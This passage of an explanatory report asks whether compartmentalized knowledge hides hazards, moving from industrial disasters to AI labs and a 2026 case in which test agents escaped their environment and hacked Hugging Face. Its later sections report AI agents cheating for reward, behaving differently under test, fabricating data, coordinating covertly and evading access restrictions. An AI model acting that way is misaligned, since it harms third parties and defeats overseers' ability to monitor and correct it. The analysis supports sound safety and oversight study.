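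## Whether compartmentalization is the cause

Careless management could have left Chernobyl's operators just as ignorant of the danger without any secrecy. Most of the earlier cases have a rival explanation of this kind. The general argument for blaming compartments runs as follows:

1. Spotting many hazards takes knowledge from several places.
2. Compartments keep that knowledge apart.
3. Nothing else in the program brings it together.
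4. Hazards therefore go unnoticed for longer than they would without compartments.

The conclusion compares the program with what would have happened without compartments, which is the hardest part to establish. If people would have kept their knowledge to themselves anyway, the compartments made no difference, even if all three premises are true.

### How disasters build up

Spotting some hazards requires knowledge from several places. At Oak Ridge, recognizing the danger took both a physicist's training and a look at the plant. But Hanford's radiation safety chief, DuPont's managers at Savannah River and the analyst who noticed the A-12's overrun each knew enough to see the problem on their own. The argument that compartmentalization hides hazards does not apply to these cases, because someone saw the problem and the organization did too little about it.

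The sociologist Barry Turner gave the best-known account of hazards that nobody sees in full. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) examined public inquiries into three disasters. He argued that a disaster has an "incubation period", during which events that conflict with accepted beliefs about safety accumulate without anyone noticing or understanding them. In his account, organizations hold rigid beliefs, ignore complaints from outsiders and attend to "decoys", lesser problems that distract them from the serious one.

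One of his cases was a rail crash at Hixon, England, in 1968. An express train hit a road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer over an automatic level crossing, killing 11 people. The crossing gave 24 seconds' warning of a train, but the transporter needed about a minute to get across. The railway knew the warning time, and the haulage company could have worked out the crossing time. Drivers of slow vehicles were supposed to telephone the signalman before crossing, but nobody with the transporter did. The crash supports the premise that recognizing a hazard can require knowledge from several places, but it also shows that such knowledge can stay apart when none of it is secret.

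### Silos without state secrets: Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because the rubber O-rings that sealed it had stiffened in the cold. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. NASA pressed the company's managers, who overruled their engineers, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

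In her 1996 book on the decision to launch Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's ordinary structure hides information from its own members. Specialists work in separate groups, and each layer of management passes a shorter summary to the next. As a result, the people at the top can miss a danger even if nobody conceals it. The senior NASA officials who approved the launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

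The engineers themselves did not use all the evidence they had. On the night before the launch, they compared temperatures only for flights with damaged O-rings. One of the worst-damaged had flown at 53°F and another at 75°F, so cold did not seem to matter much. The presidential commission on the accident later added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. NASA and Thiokol already had these records, and no secrecy rule kept anyone from using them.

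Readers of Vaughan disagree about how much missing information contributed to the decision to launch Challenger. Psych Safety stresses that the relevant facts never came together in one place. The publisher's description, reproduced in Chicago Reference's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, says that NASA's managers had all the information and went ahead despite a warning. Both are partly right, because the managers who argued with Thiokol had heard the objection but had not seen the full temperature record. They had also seen O-rings damaged on earlier flights without disaster and had come to accept the damage. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", and a better flow of information might not have prevented it.

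A real compartment played a part in the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Foam had struck its wing during launch, and engineers wanted military satellites to photograph the damage. Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* describes how managers turned them down. Investigators found that nobody in the mission's chain of command held the clearance needed to know what the satellites could photograph. But they also found no sign that anyone had tried to find out how good the pictures would be, which a cleared colleague could have told them in general terms.

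### The GM ignition switch

In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.6 million small cars because the ignition key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This cut the engine and power steering and turned off the airbags. The company knew of at least 13 deaths at the time, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, explained why the recall took more than a decade. The engineers who dealt with complaints about stalling treated it as an inconvenience, since a driver could still steer and brake, though with more effort. They did not consider that the airbags would be off. Other employees investigated crashes in which airbags had failed to open, but did not know that the key could slip. In 2006, the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stronger version under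 the same part number, so when these investigators found that newer cars did not have the problem, they could not tell why from the records.

GM had groups meant to make such connections. Valukas describes a review committee of engineers from different vehicle systems who were supposed to recognize when a problem in one system affected another. According to The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*, engineers took possible fixes to two committees in November 2004, without result. Bringing the right specialists together did not help when they thought the problem was an inconvenience.

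GM had some secrecy too. Some employees told investigators that they took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. Silos are also a convenient explanation for a company because they divide the blame among many people. Valukas chaired a law firm that worked for GM, and the Center for Auto Safety (2014) accused him of writing a corporate defense that left out evidence that senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. If the center is right, information about the defect was less scattered within GM than his report suggests.

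Hixon, *Challenger* and GM show that information often fails to reach the people who need it even without compartments. Compartments may still make the problem worse, because they are harder to get around than ordinary silos. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash worked out that the key had slipped and that this might explain why the airbags had not deployed. He had found a bulletin about the switch that GM had sent to its dealers. GM had a copy of his report, but its engineers still took years to reach the same conclusion. A secret program keeps such information from outsiders, so it has to make these connections without their help.

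### The naval reactor program

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion program is the best counterexample to the claim that secret programs have no way to bring knowledge together. It designs and oversees the reactors that drive American submarines and aircraft carriers, and most of its technical requirements are classified. Its ships had steamed more than 179 million miles by April 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026). The program itself reported 97 reactors in operation and more than 7,600 reactor-years of experience (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025).

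The program says it has never had a reactor accident. This is much stronger evidence than the similar record of the weapons complex, because it covers about 25 times as many years of operation. At the same assumed risk of 1 in 1,000 per reactor per year, the chance of no severe accident would be about 0.05%, compared with 74% for the weapons complex. But the record depends on what the program counts as a reactor accident. It leaves out the submarine *Thresher*, which sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably after its reactor shut down and left it without the power to reach the surface.

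NASA (2003) studied the program to learn from how it works. An engineer at headquarters who proposes a technical decision sends the draft to every section the decision affects and to the admiral in charge. The sections' responsibilities overlap on purpose, so that several people look at each problem from different angles. If reviewers cannot agree, they write a formal dissent, and the admiral hears both sides. About 40 people report directly to the admiral.

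Crews must report even small departures from normal operation, and other parts of the program receive the reports so that they can prevent the same problem. In 1991 congressional auditors read more than 1,700 of some 12,000 reports from the program's land-based reactors. Most of the events were trivial, such as blown fuses and loose wires. The program also studies accidents outside the program. By May 2003 it had held its seminar on *Challenger*, based partly on Vaughan's book, 143 times.

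Outsiders with clearances also read the secret safety analyses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its advisory committee on reactor safety review each new design. The program still sets and enforces its own standards, as the weapons plants did, but it has had regular outside criticism from the start.

It is hard to tell which of these features matters. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the program and ran it for more than three decades, told Congress that a successful program works as a whole and that singling out one aspect as the key would fail (Rickover, 1979, *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*). He also had advantages that most managers of secret programs lack, including steady support from Congress, conservative designs and the freedom to choose his own staff.

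The program can also miss problems. In 2014 the Navy discovered that sailors at its reactor training site in South Carolina had been sharing answers to qualification exams for at least seven years. Although the organization prides itself on reporting faults as small as a loose wire, many people knew about the cheating and did not report it.

### Inside the fence at Los Alamos

*Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Thorpe and Shapin, 2000) describes two fences at Los Alamos. One enclosed the secret Army post, and the other enclosed the laboratory within it. Inside the laboratory fence, Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium for all scientifically qualified staff. They heard reports from different parts of the laboratory, and he expected them to offer ideas on work outside their own fields. Groves considered the colloquium a security risk but let it continue.

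Oppenheimer initially accepted Groves's plan for a military laboratory, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, so he did not champion openness from the start. The scientists he wanted to recruit objected to serving as officers, and their objection prevailed because the project badly needed them.

Bad news could travel quickly in this setting. In 1944 Segrè's group found that plutonium from reactors gave off so many neutrons that it would start reacting before the pieces of the laboratory's planned gun-type bomb had fully come together. By August Oppenheimer had reorganized the laboratory around a different design. But the finding threatened the project rather than anyone's safety, and a measurement that important might have reached the top of any laboratory. Just over 2,200 people worked in the laboratory in May 1945, about half of them soldiers with technical skills, and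 many were not senior enough to attend the colloquium. Open discussion also did not prevent the deaths of Daghlian and Slotin.

Los Alamos and the naval program both kept outsiders away but let insiders share a great deal. They show that a secret program can find its hazards, but they provide little evidence about programs with strict internal compartments, where a colloquium or a widely circulated accident report would break the rules. The third premise is therefore most believable when a program has such compartments and has made no special arrangement to share information across them.

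### Loyalty and secrecy in nuclear operations

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied declassified records of American nuclear forces and found that even highly disciplined organizations learned less from close calls than they could have. On October 28, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba toward Florida. Operators had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. In November 1979, a test program caused another false alarm, of a large Soviet attack, at the headquarters responsible for defending North America.

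Sagan argued that secrecy made such errors harder to study and that loyalty discouraged people from embarrassing their units. Commanders also wanted to protect their careers, so their reports tended to play down what had gone wrong. Two false alarms 17 years apart, on different equipment, are weak evidence that nobody had learned anything. But his work is a useful warning about the naval program's methods, which depend on people being willing to report their own mistakes. Even when an organization requires reports and circulates them widely, the reports it receives can be mostly reassuring.

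### Evidence that comes mostly from disasters

Nearly all the cases in this debate became known because something went wrong. Rudolph (2002) described major disasters as a unique opportunity to study organizations under extreme conditions. When people in a secret program notice a hazard and fix it, no public inquiry follows, and the records may stay classified for decades. NASA, by contrast, chose to study the naval program because of its good record. Neither kind of case shows how a typical secret program performs.

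Testing a suspected cause, like testing a suspected warning sign, requires a comparison with programs that had no disaster. Suppose that 16 of 20 disasters happened in heavily compartmented programs. If 40% of similar programs without a disaster were just as compartmented, the odds of disaster would be six times as high in heavily compartmented programs as in others. If 80% were, the odds would be no higher. Nobody knows the real percentage for programs without a disaster.

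Hindsight makes matters worse, because investigators who know that a switch killed people will find it hard to read a complaint about stalling as an engineer would have read it in 2004. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how the war had ended, giving each group a different ending. People who were told an ending tended to rate it as more likely than did people who were told none.

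Vaughan had this problem herself. She told Times Higher Education, in *Risk in the rules*, that she had first mistaken several NASA decisions for violations, as the presidential commission had, then found that they followed NASA's rules. Turner's idea of incubation has a similar weakness, because it gives no starting point for the incubation. A reader of the crisis-management blog ccrm90 asked how far back such an account should go.

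A fair comparison would start from hazards, including those caught in time, rather than from disasters. For each hazard, researchers would record when the first sign appeared and when someone recognized the danger, since the argument is that compartmentalization delays recognition. They would compare programs with similar technology, funding and time pressure but different rules on sharing. The people judging which early signs were meaningful should not know the outcome. Researchers with clearances could begin with the naval program's thousands of event reports, if another secret program kept comparable ones.

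Counting reported problems would not work, because a low count may mean either that a program is safe or that its staff are not looking for problems. EFCOG, a group of Energy Department contractors, found in a benchmarking exercise that other federal agencies had a much lower threshold for recording problems and so identified many more of them.

The closest thing to a fair comparison in the public record is between two Manhattan Project sites, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, which worked under the same general, in the same years and with the same material. Staff at Los Alamos, who could discuss their work more freely, understood the danger, while those at Oak Ridge did not until a visitor arrived. But Los Alamos also had far more nuclear physicists, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of freer discussion from that of training.

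### How compartments can make a program safer

Dividing work can make it clear who must deal with a hazard. If everyone hears about a problem, each person may assume that someone else is handling it. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes Valukas as saying that General Motors' ignition switch went through "an astonishing number of committees", and he could not work out who had made the decisions. Rickover thought that shared responsibility meant no responsibility, and insisted on being able to name one person to blame when something went wrong.

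But a program can have clear ownership without hiding anything. Rickover attacked what he called "compartmentalization of responsibility", in which different officials each ran a piece of a program. He wanted one person to be responsible for the whole program, and that person would need to see all of it. His engineers owned particular problems, while their colleagues read and criticized their work.

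Groves's claim that compartments keep people focused also has some merit. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, points out that Groves saw the scientists' work as only one of many parts the project needed. A chemist who follows every debate in physics has less time to watch her own equipment. But somebody has to decide in advance what is irrelevant, and the Army's officers would have judged slow neutrons irrelevant to the chemists at Oak Ridge.

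Separation can also protect independent judgment. If everyone talked from the start, they might all adopt the same mistake. The naval program's two laboratories must send headquarters their technical recommendations without first asking what headquarters wants to hear, and when one laboratory leads a design, the other reviews it. The separation only needs to be temporary, because the opinions are useful only once someone compares them.

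Compartments do most for safety when the knowledge itself is dangerous. Someone who learns how to build a bomb or make a germ deadlier can cause harm far outside the program, and the knowledge can't be taken back. A program may reasonably accept some risk of accidents to limit how many people have such knowledge. The trade-off is usually less severe because a warning rarely has to include the most dangerous details. Feynman's explanation at Oak Ridge, for example, did not have to cover how to set off a bomb.

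## How AI developers divide knowledge, and how a state project might

Companies that build advanced AI also hold knowledge that could do harm if misused. Their most valuable secrets are model weights and algorithmic insights. Model weights are the billions of numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable computers. Algorithmic insights are methods that make training cheaper or models better, such as a new way of choosing training data.

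*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, explains why insights are harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are in code, documents, chat messages and employees' heads. Some of the most valuable are short enough to give away in a phone call. A thief with enough computers and skilled engineers could also apply a stolen training method to every later model.

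Protecting a model's weights affects hazard spotting differently from protecting an insight. Employees can use and test a model without being able to copy its weights, although some research requires direct access to them. But to protect an insight, a company has to keep some of its own people from learning it.

### Information tenting at OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted a system called "information tenting". Only team members cleared for a project could see its code and data, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The system covered the reasoning model o1, and McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that only employees cleared for o1 could discuss it in shared office space.

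OpenAI began tightening its security in 2024 and sped up the effort after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that OpenAI said had improperly copied its own. But OpenAI denied that any specific breach had prompted the changes, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

One person complained to the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing". The same person said the company later told more people what they needed to know while keeping other things from them. All-or-nothing access excludes most of the company, but the people included can see the whole project. The change could make hazards easier to spot, because more people see part of a project, or harder, because fewer may see all of it.

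These accounts all come from one newspaper article that relied on unnamed people, so they do not confirm one another. They describe slower work and harder collaboration between teams, but no missed hazard.

More recent cases show why companies compartmentalize information and how they sometimes share it more widely. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room to capture conversations about the company's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). Under OpenAI's new training rules, automated alerts go to its safety, security and research teams (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Anthropic has given outside evaluators the same system access as employees (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*,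 2026).

### Models kept for internal use

More than two dozen sources told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (Mills, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). Many employees no longer believe that these models can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to reserve future models for internal deployment (use inside the company before or without public release). Some think the companies should stop training new models.

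Internal deployment keeps a powerful model away from criminals and careless users, but also from most of the people who might notice something wrong with it. Suppose a model does something alarming once in a million conversations. If the public has 100 million conversations with it a day, the behavior will appear about 100 times daily. If employees have 100,000, it will appear about once every ten days, perhaps to someone who doesn't recognize it. Employees are probably better than most customers at recognizing odd behavior, which makes up for some of the difference. But if the company divides them into compartments, fewer of them will be able to compare what they have seen.

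Keeping a model inside the company does not contain every hazard either. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

### RAND's five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization the central organizing principle for protecting insights. They propose five security levels. Each level is designed to stop a more capable attacker than the one below it and includes all the measures of the lower levels.

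| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | How the company divides knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 | It has no compartments, so any employee can read any insight |
| 2 | A professional hacker with up to $10,000 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3 | A criminal group with up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Compartments have codewords and access lists, and software enforces them |
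| 4 | A leading spy agency's standard operation, with up to $10 million | Each compartment also has its own encryption keys |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation, with up to $1 billion | Staff in the most sensitive compartments work in separate facilities and belong to only one compartment |

The levels describe what it would take to protect a given insight from a given attacker. They do not specify which insights a company should protect, and level 5 is not recommended to anyone in particular.

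It is unclear how common even informal compartments are. The authors think many developers have probably already adopted the level 1 and 2 measures. But they call level 2 a meaningful departure from the open culture at many organizations, and in an example they label level 1 "current best practice". OpenAI's tents, as the Financial Times described them, resemble the access lists of level 3, and its fingerprint scanners and offline computers resemble level 4 measures.

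### Dr. Chen's question

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary company. Its training team has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power than competitors use. Dr. Chen, who works on the team that chooses the training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

In a company with no protections, an employee might paste a complete method worth hundreds of millions of dollars into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and a colleague might save it on her laptop. A hacker who broke into any one of their accounts could steal it.

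At level 2, Dr. Chen asks her manager, who contacts the head of the training team. The team head sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data but keeps the recipe private.

At level 3, the training team's compartment is called ALPINE and Dr. Chen's is called SUMMIT. The person in charge of ALPINE authorizes a transfer, and an ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques and settings. The summary goes through a channel that logs every transfer. Monitoring software raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before.

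At level 5, Dr. Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. She sends her request through administrators who are not cleared for its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary in their secure facility, and a security officer reviews it. Staff then hand it over on a removable drive, with two people present.

Dr. Chen gets her answer every time, though more slowly at the higher levels. She knows exactly which fact she needs, and the training team can give it to her without revealing how the recipe works.

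### The same question about safety

The following variation is not part of the RAND scenario. Suppose a new model often reports that its code has passed tests that it never ran. Dr. Chen's team finds nothing in the data to explain this, so she asks the training team whether its training recipe could.

To save computing power, the training recipe rewards the model for reporting that its code passed the tests, and nobody reruns them to check. The model has learned that it can earn the reward just by claiming success. The training team knows that the tests aren't rerun but has seen only the model's rising scores. Dr. Chen has seen the false claims, and she might trace them to the missing check in an afternoon if she could read the whole recipe.

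At level 2, Dr. Chen can no longer check the recipe herself. The head of the training team sees the shortcut as a way to save money and may sincerely reply that nothing in the recipe encourages lying. A summary would help her only if it mentioned the shortcut, and the team head has no reason to mention it without already suspecting it. But no software or formal rule stops her from going back with examples, and a persistent employee could probably get the answer.

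At level 3, Dr. Chen can't see the details she needs, because the summary must leave out the recipe's techniques and settings. She could send examples of the false claims to ALPINE and let its researchers look for the cause. This might work well if they had time and considered it their problem. If they found nothing, she would have to ask other teams, such as the ones that design the tests or run the finished model. The monitoring system flags requests to many compartments as possible spying, and her search for an unknown cause would look much like an attempt to collect secrets. She might stop asking after a visit from the security staff.

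Level 4 adds a risk of false information. Its measures include "canary traps", slightly altered versions of training recipes and other documents whose changes help identify who leaked them. An investigator who unknowingly worked from an altered recipe could rule out the real cause of the behavior or pursue a false one.

At level 5, Dr. Chen cannot look for a helpful colleague in ALPINE, and the administrators who handle her request can't judge whether it is urgent. If both teams are among the most sensitive compartments, nobody belongs to both, so nobody is likely to see both the shortcut and the false claims. Finding the cause would also take several exchanges. If it took six, with two working days each for approval, review and delivery, the answer would arrive after 12 working days, and the company might keep training the model in the meantime. At Oak Ridge, Segrè found the danger by walking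 through a plant that was not his own, which level 5 would make almost impossible.

The example is unfavorable to compartments because the cause and the symptom are in different compartments. If bad data had caused the false claims, Dr. Chen's team could have found the problem on its own at any level.

### What the RAND report counts as a cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based the levels partly on a May 2025 workshop with 20 participants, half of whom took part remotely in their own time. The participants included four experts in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in attacks that work through people, such as bribery, as well as one in AI research and one in AI safety.

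The participants disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture. The report discusses this harm at length but does not weigh the risk that compartments will keep staff from noticing an unsafe model. It recommends protecting whistleblowers, but only when they report security concerns. It acknowledges that AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas, but treats this as a problem of organizing their work.

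The omission partly reflects the report's scope, which is preventing theft and leaks. Still, a company that used the report to decide how strict to be would underestimate the drawbacks of levels 3 to 5. According to the report, the constraints at level 5 allow no exceptions, even when critical operational problems arise. The 2009 executive order on government secrets is more flexible, because it allows emergency disclosure when lives are in imminent danger.

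### The case for strict compartments

Strict compartments would greatly limit what a thief could take. At level 4, an attacker who controlled every computer in SUMMIT still couldn't read ALPINE's files, which are encrypted with different keys. At level 5, the attacker would need a separate operation against each compartment. A spy who got a job at the company could steal only the information in one compartment. This matters because the workshop participants considered human spies and careless talk the most serious threat, and locks on the servers do little against either.

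Theft can also create safety hazards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some insights could help people without expertise develop dangerous capabilities. Methods for improving a model after its main training are often cheap, so a small group could apply them to a model that anyone can download. A company whose rivals caught up by stealing its methods might also feel pressure to spend less time on safety tests.

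A company can protect some secrets more strictly than others. The paper gives the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Dr. Chen could then keep questioning the training team while the model stayed well guarded. The company could reserve stricter compartments for insights specific to dangerous capabilities, such as those that would help someone make a weapon. This seems a sensible compromise for many companies, but it would leave their general training methods exposed to foreign intelligence agencies, which have good reason to want them.

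### A secret state project

A government that built advanced AI in secret would probably start near the top of RAND's scale. Level 5 borrows measures that governments already use, including security clearances and the building standards for rooms that hold sensitive compartmented information, though a company might need official help to adopt them. Officials could run the project as a special access program, and they would see Dr. Chen's difficulties as normal.

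AI would also make the need-to-know rule harder to enforce. A model trained on secret files may reveal their contents to anyone who asks in the right way (Fortune, 2026), so an assistant trained on a whole agency's files could expose information across compartments. Officials might respond by training a separate model for each compartment. Each model would then have fewer users, and a fault shared by several models would be harder to notice.

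A state project could instead copy Los Alamos or the naval reactor program, with strict outer security and freer discussion inside. But one spy on the inside could learn a great deal, as Fuchs did. An insight that can be explained in a phone call would be even easier to pass on than a bomb design, so officials would have a stronger argument than Groves had for compartmentalizing knowledge within the project.

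## Signs of an unsafe AI model spread across teams

A problem like Dr. Chen's can arise in a company that has no codewords or access lists. The people who train a model, test it, run its computers, guard its network and use it at work each see a different part of its behavior. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble several times in the previous two months.

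OpenAI published the fullest account on August 26, in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Many copies of the models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. Their task was ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software.

### What each team would see first

The table lists five signs of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported the case of the invented earnings data. The other cases come from OpenAI's technical report.

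| Team | Sign | Case disclosed in 2026 | Innocent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training staff | The model earns reward by cheating | An agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. It got hold of the original, copied it and earned the reward | The task has a bug, and staff fix such bugs all the time |
| Evaluators | The model behaves differently under test | Models attacked surrounding systems over 100 times less often with the instructions and software customers get than in the test set-up | The set-ups differ, so the behavior differs too |
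| Infrastructure staff | Unexplained traffic or an outage | Heavy use by agents knocked out a shared software service on July 4 | Busy services sometimes fail |
| Security staff | Odd use of credentials | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity on July 19 | An engineer is trying something new, or a hacking test is working as planned |
| Internal users | Deceptive or sabotaged work | A model that could not find some earnings data made it up | Models often get facts wrong by accident |

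The innocent explanations are usually right. OpenAI says that all current leading language models sometimes cheat for reward, and that developers often want a model to find shortcuts. So many cases are already known that a new one can look routine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. As in the worked example with five compartments, a manager who sees one sign may reasonably carry on even when all five together would justify stopping.

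OpenAI learned how much its models had cheated in training only when it searched its records after the attack. The search showed that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had both become more common during the training that produced the models involved. Training staff could have seen this first, but apparently nobody had looked.

### The warnings before the break-in

This timeline is based on OpenAI's report. The "message board" was an internal software service where agents had begun leaving one another notes in May, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. In one of the first notes, an agent asked whether anyone had a file that was missing from its task.

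| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report does not name the team or say whom it told |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
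| July 4–7 | The shared service failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Staff shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed flaws and told the software's maker. Hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Nothing, although agents left the test environment on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face from July 11 | Nothing |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
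| July 19–21 | The monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff stopped the test, contacted Hugging Face on July 20 and made OpenAI's role public the next day |

Months before the break-in, two employees had also emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, reports that the employees said the company added no new security controls. It also quotes a spokesman who said that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

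OpenAI did act on another warning around this time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods. During one test, staff told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service, but the rules of the public contest it was attempting required posting them on the website GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its internet access and posted the results on GitHub. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, and added monitoring before letting a limited group use it again.

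OpenAI restored access several weeks before July 20, so the pause probably came before the June 27 alert or around the same time. Some people at the company therefore probably knew by then that a persistent model might break out of its test environment. Neither of OpenAI's accounts says whether the on-call staff knew this.

### Who knew and who acted

The June 27 decision is the clearest failure to act. The responders knew about the message board and which test the agents came from, yet the on-call staff advised against stopping it. Their reasons are not public, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. They may have thought the alert was harmless because a hacking test normally produces activity that looks like hacking.

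The clearest communication failure came a week later, when the shared service broke down. Responders had found the message board on June 27, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about it or understand why it mattered. Staff fixed the flaws they had found, and the hacking tests resumed within two days. By July 8 the agents had set up a new board.

The late-May observation is harder to classify because the public record does not show where the information went. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses a conference talk by OpenAI to date the start of the next model's training to June 11, about two weeks after the observation. That model, which later did most of the damage at Hugging Face, could read the notes that earlier agents had left on the board. If its trainers had known about the board, they could have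 closed it first.

The employees' emails reached people with the power to act, so the response to them is another case of inaction. But the employees were warning about weak monitoring in general, and nothing in the newspaper's account indicates that they knew about the message board.

None of these sources cites compartmentalization as a cause. OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' behavior did not fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognizing it could take several kinds of specialist. It plans to define when staff must escalate a warning, which teams must respond and who may stop a test, which would address poor coordination. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* adds that OpenAI first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue. Someone who sees a security issue will fix the hole, but that does not stop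 a model from looking for others. General Motors' engineers made a similar mistake when they classified stalling as an inconvenience.

Only a small number of employees used the research model that did most of the damage, and OpenAI has used information tenting on other projects. Either restriction could in principle have kept a warning from someone who needed it, but there is no evidence that it did. What is known about who noticed what inside OpenAI comes mostly from the company itself. METR and the safety group Redwood Research independently investigated the agents' behavior, but OpenAI's own response was outside their scope, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

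Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concluded that OpenAI had missed warning signs and failed to act on them, which fits the record. The headline of TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes too far, because OpenAI conceded only that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Stopping the test for a day or two in June might have changed little, since the agents escaped again within days of the July shutdown. Halting it until someone understood why the agents were cooperating would have had a better chance of preventing the breach.

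OpenAI identified its own role only by comparing its findings with Hugging Face's. When the two companies were in touch on July 17, OpenAI was asking only about its own data. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and they called to warn the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' part in the attack until a week after it happened.

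### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the team's work went to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and concludes that "no single team now holds the whole picture".

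OpenAI denied on August 18 that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW added the denial to its article and admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. TNW said nobody disputed that senior staff in different teams were now responsible for different risks, so the disagreement is partly about whether that amounts to disbanding the team.

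Someone at OpenAI could have the whole picture even if TNW's line about it is true of teams. Jain could have it if the research leaders pass on the signs they see as well as their conclusions. OpenAI's technical report also describes a Safety Advisory Group of safety leaders from different parts of the company, which judges what new models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate. Nothing public shows whether Jain or the group heard about the message board before the break-in.

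TNW also gave the case for spreading risk staff among the teams that build the models. A central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, and its members may work far from the engineers who know the models best. Someone who works beside those engineers is more likely to notice an odd result the day it appears. But that person may also report to a manager with a release date to meet, much as the safety staff at the nuclear weapons plants reported to people with production targets.

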